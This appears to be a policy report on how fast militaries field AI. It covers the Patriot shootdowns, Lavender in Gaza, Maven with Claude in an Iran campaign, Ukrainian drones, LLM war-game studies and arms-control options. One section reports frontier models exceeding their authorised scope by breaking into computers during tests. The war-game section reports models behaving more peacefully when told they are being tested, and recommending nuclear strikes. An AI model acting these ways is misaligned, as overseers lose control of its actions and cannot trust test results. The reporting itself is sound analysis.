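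Yet the crews' trust was usually justified. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and the board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A slower procedure might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through.

The board thought that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such observations, two shootdowns would mean a failure rate of one in a million. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less often than that would take about three million trials without a failure, more than any army could fly. The weakness in the identification system could be found without such a test, because the system had already performed badly in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that this had never led to a lasting repair.

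Having a person at the controls was not enough of a safeguard either. The British inquiry noted that the crew had been trained on generic threats but not on how to spot a false alarm. According to Armed Forces Journal, US Army researchers recommended more effective operator control and reassessing how much expertise crews need. Hawley (2017), a psychologist who led the army's later work on the vigilance of Patriot crews, described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. The board's full report is secret, and the board acknowledged in its public summary that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

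### AI-supported targeting in Gaza

Israel's military said in 2023 that it used a system called the Gospel to produce targets quickly. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on another program, Lavender, for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at one point it had marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants.

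According to these officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names before the army approved wide use, and judged about 90 per cent correct. If that rate held for all 37,000, the program would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that in the first weeks of the war commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant.

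The Israeli military denied much of this in a reply that the *Guardian* published. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders must assess each strike under international law.

Both sides therefore agree that software helped analysts find targets. The number of people marked, the 20-second checks and the casualty limits remain allegations, though broadly consistent accounts from six insiders are better evidence than a single account. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, without separating fighters from civilians. No public record shows which strikes followed from a Lavender rating.

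Even a full record might not show how much harm the software caused, because people set the limit on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. If commanders accepted 15 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant, many civilians would have died even if the program never misidentified anyone. The software could have made such a policy far more destructive by supplying thousands of names.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

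The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used the Maven Smart System to find targets and to choose the units and weapons to strike them. Project Maven dates from 2017, and Palantir, the software firm that builds the Maven Smart System, combined the system with Anthropic's Claude in late 2024. Hegseth's January memorandum therefore cannot have brought either product into use, though it may have encouraged officers to rely on them more.

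The American campaign in Iran was fast. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

AI's contribution to that pace is less certain. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But Caine's briefing mentioned hundreds of "preplanned" targets, and analysts may have chosen and checked some of these long before. Claude's precise function is still secret, according to HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict*. Al-Monitor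 (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike. Tech Brew reports that experts think this review is becoming a rubber stamp, but the public figures are not enough to show whether they are right. One team checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, while 50 teams sharing the work would have 72 minutes. The department has not published how many people reviewed targets or how many targets they rejected, and the number rejected would be more useful.

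The worst known civilian harm came on the first day, when a cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The *New York Times* reported, citing US officials, that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had changed use.

Accounts differ on AI's part in this strike. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. Both accounts may be partly right, because a targeting program that relies on an old map will repeat the map's errors. A careful analyst with a recent photograph might have noticed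 a playground, but analysts made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps.

The public evidence also does not show how the department tested the combination of Maven and Claude. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark in which frontier models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Those rates do not carry over to targeting, because Maven gives the model military data to work with, but they are a reason to measure the error rate in the real system. In May the department raised the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most secret networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry, who support much of the drive for speed, say it did not expand its evaluation capacity to match.

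### Short cycles in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the best evidence that fast fielding can work. Its soldiers send video and complaints directly to small drone makers, who may change a radio, camera or piece of software within days or weeks. Units then test the new version in combat and order more if it works. Most attack drones send back video until the last moment, so the makers can often see how one failed.

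Drones made this way have done enormous damage. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a defence research institute in London, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. The drones' low price can justify a failure rate that an army would normally reject. If a drone costs $500 and one in four reaches its target, each hit costs $2,000, and the target may be a tank worth millions.

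Most of these drones depend on a human pilot, so their success is partly due to cheap manufacturing. AI has helped mainly with the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software that steers the drone through this stretch raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Her figures come from people involved in the Ukrainian programme, so they may be optimistic. Even a smaller rise, from 15 to 45 per cent, would let a unit destroy three times as many targets with the same number of drones.

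Slower development also failed in Ukraine. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, told Congress in 2024 that the American Excalibur guided shell at first hit its target about 70 per cent of the time, but that Russian jamming cut this to 6 per cent within six weeks. The shell had passed long and careful trials, but the enemy adapted faster than its makers did.

Ukraine could tolerate so many failures because most of them were harmless to its own side. A drone that loses its signal usually falls in a field, and the pilot sends another. Most civilians have fled the area near the front, so a drone that misses its target there is also less likely to hit someone's home. But an air defence system that mistakes a friendly jet for a missile can destroy an expensive aircraft and kill its crew. Ukraine's method is therefore a good model for developing jamming-resistant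 radios and cheap attack drones, but a poor one for software that decides who is an enemy.

Russia shortened its cycles too. It was the first to make wide use of drones flown on long fibre-optic cables, which cannot be jammed, and both sides now fly them. Ukraine has had to work quickly just to avoid falling behind, and its speed has rarely given it a lasting lead.

### How fast systems might cause escalation

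A weapon that fails cheaply can still start a crisis if the other side takes the failure for an attack. Suppose two hostile navies patrol the same strait with drones and automated defences:

1. One of State B's drones loses its radio link and drifts towards a ship from State A. The ship's software classifies it as an attacker.
2. The ship shoots the drone down within seconds, as its commanders have authorised in advance.
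3. State B's software records an unprovoked attack. Officers on the coast put their missile batteries on alert and switch on the targeting radars.
4. State A's software treats the radars as a sign that missiles will follow, and recommends destroying the batteries first. The commander has two minutes and fears losing the ship.
5. The commander approves the strike and people die. Both governments learn of the drone only afterwards, and each has a record that seems to show that the other attacked first.

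Only the second step requires a weapon that fires by itself. Officers make the decisions at the later steps, but they have little time and rely on software to understand what is happening. The Patriot shootdowns show that the first two steps are realistic. Those shootdowns led to inquiries rather than retaliation because they hit allies, who could communicate by telephone.

Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A five-second pause in trading on one exchange helped to stop the fall, but rival armed forces have no shared authority that can impose such a pause.

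No war is known to have begun or widened in this way, and uncrewed systems can give leaders a reason to hold back. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump approved a strike in response, then called it off, saying that it would kill about 150 people when the drone had carried nobody. Fast missile defences may also help, since a commander who expects to stop an attack has less reason to strike first. The danger is greatest when software both shortens the time to decide and makes waiting seem fatal.

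### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states, because nobody can stage a real crisis to see how AI would advise leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. Developers have long since replaced those models.

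Four studies from 2026 tested newer models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers against each other. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked expert-written multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) compared results across languages, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) examined what happens when a model learns that it is taking a test.

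| Study | Models | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | 380,560 responses | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers on escalation, nuclear threats in 8–22% |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language | Some models launched far less often in Japanese |
| Chupilkin | 20 | 12,800 judgements | Mention of a test cut willingness to start a war by 13 points out of 100 |

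The first two results differ partly because they count different things. The two players in Payne's games together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47 per cent of games. The design of the games probably explains much of the rest of the gap. Payne told some players that "this opportunity may not come again" and gave others a deadline. A random rule sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and it caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars.

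GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. But *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) also found that every game ended in conflict when the number of rounds was finite. Allowing the players to communicate reduced the share of games that ended in conflict from 65 to 42.5 per cent. In Payne's 21 games, no player used any of the eight available actions that ranged from a small concession to surrender.

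Small changes in wording also affected the answers. In Touchent's scenario, a state with nuclear weapons faces an opponent that has none and cannot retaliate. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in no Japanese runs. But five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the language. The models were instructed to win and given no instructions about civilians, so a launch was always the best move under the rules.

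A simulation like this is weak evidence of what a real command would do. A model playing a leader doesn't have to deal with staff, lawyers or allies, and nobody dies if it is wrong. Armed forces also connect models to their own documents and tools, which may change the answers. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so their results cannot show whether people would have been more cautious. They do cite an earlier study in which models could be more aggressive than experts.

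Chupilkin's result is another reason for doubt. He asked 20 models to rate their willingness to order a war from 0 to 100, and the average was about 21. When he added a sentence calling this a test of alignment with human values, the average fell to about 7, and every model's score dropped. A model's answers in a simulation may therefore be more peaceful than its advice in a real headquarters if it identifies the simulation as a test, or more warlike if it treats it as a game.

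The inconsistency of the models' answers is the finding most relevant to defence ministries. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, with the options in a different order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A planner who asks once will see a confident recommendation and will not know that asking again might produce a different one.

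### Frontier models that exceeded their limits

Developers also saw frontier models exceed their authorised scope outside war games in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during cyber security tests, and in Anthropic's case staff had set up the tests wrongly. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI later shelved the release of a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. None of these was a military operation, and a model that drafts reports has fewer chances to do such damage than one with hacking tools. But defence departments now field frontier models soon after their release. Anthropic disclosed its incidents in late July, although the tests dated back to April, so a 30-day check could easily miss a fault of this kind.

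### No slower war to compare with

Nobody can rerun a war with slower fielding to compare the outcomes. Without Maven, American forces might have hit fewer targets in Iran and killed fewer civilians, or the campaign might have lasted longer and killed more. People drawing up a target list by hand from the same old map might also have included the school in Minab. If Ukraine had tested its drones for longer, it would have had fewer of them in 2023, but nobody knows how much ground it would have lost.

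Better records would allow a partial comparison. An army could give a new tool to some units before others and compare their results, or publish how many of its strikes hit the wrong target before and after it adopted AI. It would have to count total mistakes as well as the rate, because if AI halved the rate but let the army carry out three times as many strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half. Neither the United States nor Israel has published such figures.

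## What could let states compete without giving up caution?

A government can impose some safeguards on its own forces without asking a rival to do the same. These are the easiest to start, and several would slow it down only slightly, but a later minister can often undo them. Agreements between rivals could reduce the fear that makes them rush, but the United States and China have so far agreed on very little that either could verify.

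### A testing office that can stop a weapon

One proposal is to give independent testers a veto. A system that failed its trials would stay out of service until its makers fixed it or a named minister overruled the testers in writing.

The US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to Pentagon leaders and Congress but cannot end a programme, according to *Test subject*, an article on Hegseth's cuts. The office's work can still lead to a cancellation. In 1985, two years after Congress created the office, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after poor results in operational tests. The army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

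The office has since become weaker. In June 2026, the GAO found that the office's remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle, some of it in unfamiliar fields. The auditors warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The administration also wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

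Many AI programmes may fall outside the oversight of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E. Its legal duty covers programmes above certain cost thresholds and any others that it or the defence secretary designates, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, and software is often cheap. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether to require oversight of classified and fast-track programmes too.

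Military leaders complain that the office is too risk-averse, gets involved too late and takes too long to report. A veto would make each of these faults more damaging. It would also tempt testers to refuse approval whenever they were unsure. A deadline of, say, 60 days would limit the delay, but only if the office had enough staff to meet it.

### Faster tests and fielding in stages

An army with more test ranges can finish testing sooner without running fewer trials. One range running 20 trials a day would take 150 days to complete the 2,995 needed to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but five would take 30. If the five ranges had different landscapes, the trials would also be less likely to all miss the same weakness.

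The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a central register of American test sites, including those of universities and companies. The hubs would still need trained staff and people to play the enemy, who are harder to find than empty land.

Simulation is cheaper, and it lets engineers run thousands of mock air raids overnight. But a simulation includes only what its designers thought of. A simulation of the war the Patriot's planners expected would not have prepared crews for a sky full of friendly aircraft. Simulations are therefore better at finding faults than at showing how often a system will fail in a real war.

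Fielding in stages means that forces can use low-risk tools at once while they test the dangerous ones for longer. Britain already sends riskier projects to more senior officials. An army could also apply stages to a single program, such as one that marks military vehicles in drone video:

| Stage | What the program may do | Likely harm from an error | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
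| 1 | Mark old video that analysts have already checked | Wasted time | Error rates by terrain and weather |
| 2 | Suggest where analysts should look first | A missed vehicle | Comparison with analysts working without it |
| 3 | Mark targets for operators in areas without civilians | An attack on friendly troops | Live trials with decoys and jamming, then trials in towns |
| 4 | Mark targets for operators in towns | Civilian deaths | None, but a serious error returns it to stage 3 |

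Soldiers may not keep to the stages. A commander under fire may want to skip from stage 2 to stage 4. The army would have to restrict what the software can do in each place, because a written rule alone would be easy to ignore.

### Limits set by Congress

Statutes are harder to escape than a department's own rules. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, for instance, cannot waive them.

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 mostly created procedures. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, it requires a committee of senior officials to set policy on the evaluation and risks of advanced AI. It also requires a standard way to assess the AI models the defence department uses. These provisions may improve decisions, but neither bans the fielding of any weapon.

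The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its fiscal 2027 bill, approved in June 2026. The bill would put the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law and add criteria for testing. Autonomous weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and operators would have to be able to supervise and stop them. The bill would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch or to monitor or profile individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The same senators urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so they evidently thought legal limits were compatible with rapid adoption.

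The House bill combines a programme for reporting AI incidents with a framework for deploying new models quickly, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee also wants a record of failures and near misses, so incident reporting has a good chance of surviving negotiations between the two chambers.

None of the fiscal 2027 provisions is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July, but the Senate has not debated its own. Staff are working on a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating in late November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). Even if the bills expire, the Senate's rules could return, because they largely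 follow a proposal by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee from January.

The Senate's wording allows a lot of discretion. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", although the new requirements for supervision and shutdown make that phrase more concrete. The nuclear ban does not cover targeting, so software could still help choose what to destroy as long as a person decided to launch. American law also does not slow foreign rivals, which is the main reason for seeking international rules.

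### Declarations and summits

The broadest agreements on military AI are voluntary. In the American-led Political Declaration of 2023, governments promise to test systems for defined uses, train their operators and keep the ability to switch the systems off. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), each of which ended with a text that governments could endorse.

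| Agreement | Who supported it | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the United States | China and Russia |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | The United States and China |
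| UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, December 2024 | 159 states | Russia and North Korea voted against |

The Political Declaration gave allies a common vocabulary and a reason to compare their practices. It added little to US policy, which already contained most of the declaration's promises. An early version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials removed that passage before other states endorsed the final text.

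Support for the REAIM texts has fallen, and in 2026 neither of the two leading AI powers signed. At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. Nobody checks whether the states that did sign have changed their testing.

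In a 2024 resolution, the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. Such resolutions are not binding, and a change of government can reverse a country's position. The United States voted for a separate resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against another in 2025.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to blind people before armies had used them widely, which shows that early limits are possible. But armies expect much more from autonomy than from blinding lasers, which offered little military benefit.

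The convention's 2021 review conference ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, as Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported. The next one, which closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did too. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Members decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. Russian complaints about procedure had already forced organisers to cancel several meetings that week, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports.

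Members agreed that government experts should spend two years writing an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) reports that the experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity.

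Supporters could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly backed a call for negotiations. In 1997, a large group of countries banned anti-personnel mines through separate talks. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had left it by February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could come under the same pressure if the main military powers didn't join.

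### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such commitment between the two countries, but it included no way to verify compliance. It also doesn't cover the warnings a leader would act on, so a president could make the final decision and still start a nuclear war because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

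Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*). They did not say which incidents the channel would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. As of early December, neither government appeared to have published rules for the incident channel.

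After the meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in different ways, as covering first "any military decisions", then "major military actions", and later the launch of a major operation. The last version would allow a general to approve an air campaign and let software choose every target.

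China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Unless the two governments publish a joint text, outsiders cannot tell which version, if any, China accepted.

### Why is software harder to inspect than missiles?

Missiles are large, and replacing them takes a factory and a lot of time. States can use satellites to count the silos that hold them. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

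An inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot's approval to attack, and a software update could remove that requirement within a day.

Suppose a state secretly puts banned software on 50 of its 1,000 drones. Inspectors who examined 20 drones at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50. Such odds might deter cheating with missiles, but a state with drones could load permitted software onto all 1,000 before the inspectors arrived and put the banned version back after they left.

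Inspecting AI software would also reveal more than inspecting missiles. Knowing a missile's length does little to help an enemy stop it, but engineers with a copy of target-recognition software could search for paint patterns that fool it. Few armed forces would therefore hand over a copy.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who study arms control, proposed in 2013 that states keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's commands. Each state would give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits the file. A state accused of letting a machine choose its target could then open the record to show that a person had chosen it. The target-selection records in the Senate bill could be a start, though a fingerprint can't reveal an attack that a state never recorded.

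### Hotlines, shared tests and chips

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A similar line for AI incidents would let a government explain that a drone or software agent had malfunctioned before the other side retaliated.

An AI incident channel between the US and China would need a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, says that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. He says the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. The channel would also work only if both governments answered. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's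 defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Even a working channel is too slow for a ship's captain with two minutes to decide, so it is more likely to stop a clash from growing than to prevent one.

Rivals can also share ways of testing without sharing the results. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, spoke publicly about the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using American nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to build its own. Bessent said in November 2026 that American and Chinese officials expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Head Topics, *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). A good test of whether a system can tell airliners from missiles would make everyone safer, but it could also help a rival field a better weapon sooner. A shared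 test also wouldn't stop a government from ignoring a bad result.

Computing hardware is easier to count than software. Developers train frontier models on many thousands of specialised chips, usually in buildings large enough to see from space. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips store occasional snapshots of the models they train, so that inspectors could compare them with what the owner had declared.

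This might make it possible to verify a limit on the largest models, but it would miss much of military AI. An army can use far fewer chips to train a program that recognises vehicles, then run it on a small chip inside a drone. It can also download an open model that someone else has trained.

China would have reason to distrust chip monitoring too. The United States uses its control of advanced chips to hold China back, and it tightened its restrictions again in November 2026, according to AsiaOne. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that American-designed monitors served the same purpose.

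### What the Incidents at Sea agreement did

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other so closely that some collided. The American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet ships on two consecutive days in May 1967. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required captains to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and avoid simulated attacks on each other's ships. Naval officers met every year to discuss complaints. The agreement did not limit the number or type of weapons.

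The agreement avoided the problem of verification because each navy could see what the other's ships did. Both also wanted to avoid losing ships and sailors by accident. Incidents became rarer and less serious but did not stop. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It could, for example, require drones to stay a set distance from foreign warships and to send an agreed signal if they lose contact with their operators. A ship's crew could see whether a drone had kept its distance without knowing anything about its software. In the imagined clash between two navies in a strait, State A's crew would have known from the signal that the drone was probably lost rather than attacking.

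An attacker could fake that signal, so a captain would still have to shoot at a drone that came too close. More importantly, both sides must want to avoid the encounter. The United States and China agreed rules for meetings between their ships in 2014 and between their aircraft in 2015. The US defence department still counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. If Chinese commanders use near misses to push American forces away from areas China claims, they may not want drones to keep their distance either.

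### Would rivals keep their word?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The convention had no inspections, and the international agreements on military AI have none either.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and lost little by keeping its word, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A state that gave up good targeting software while its rival secretly kept using its own might lose far more.

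Rules may also constrain open societies more than closed ones. American auditors report publicly on the defence department's failures, journalists investigate its strikes, and companies can sue it. Outsiders have no comparable view of the Chinese military. If both countries broke the same treaty, the American violations would probably come to light first.

These are good reasons not to give up a useful weapon for a promise nobody can check, but much weaker reasons for a state to skip testing its own weapons. The US Army, for example, did not need a promise from any rival to repair the Patriot's identification system.

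A promise can still help a little, because states in the two-state game are sometimes careful only if they expect their rival to be careful too. But a promise that a state can break without penalty should not raise that expectation much. Published test standards and incident counts would be more convincing, but they would also show a rival where a country's weapons fail.
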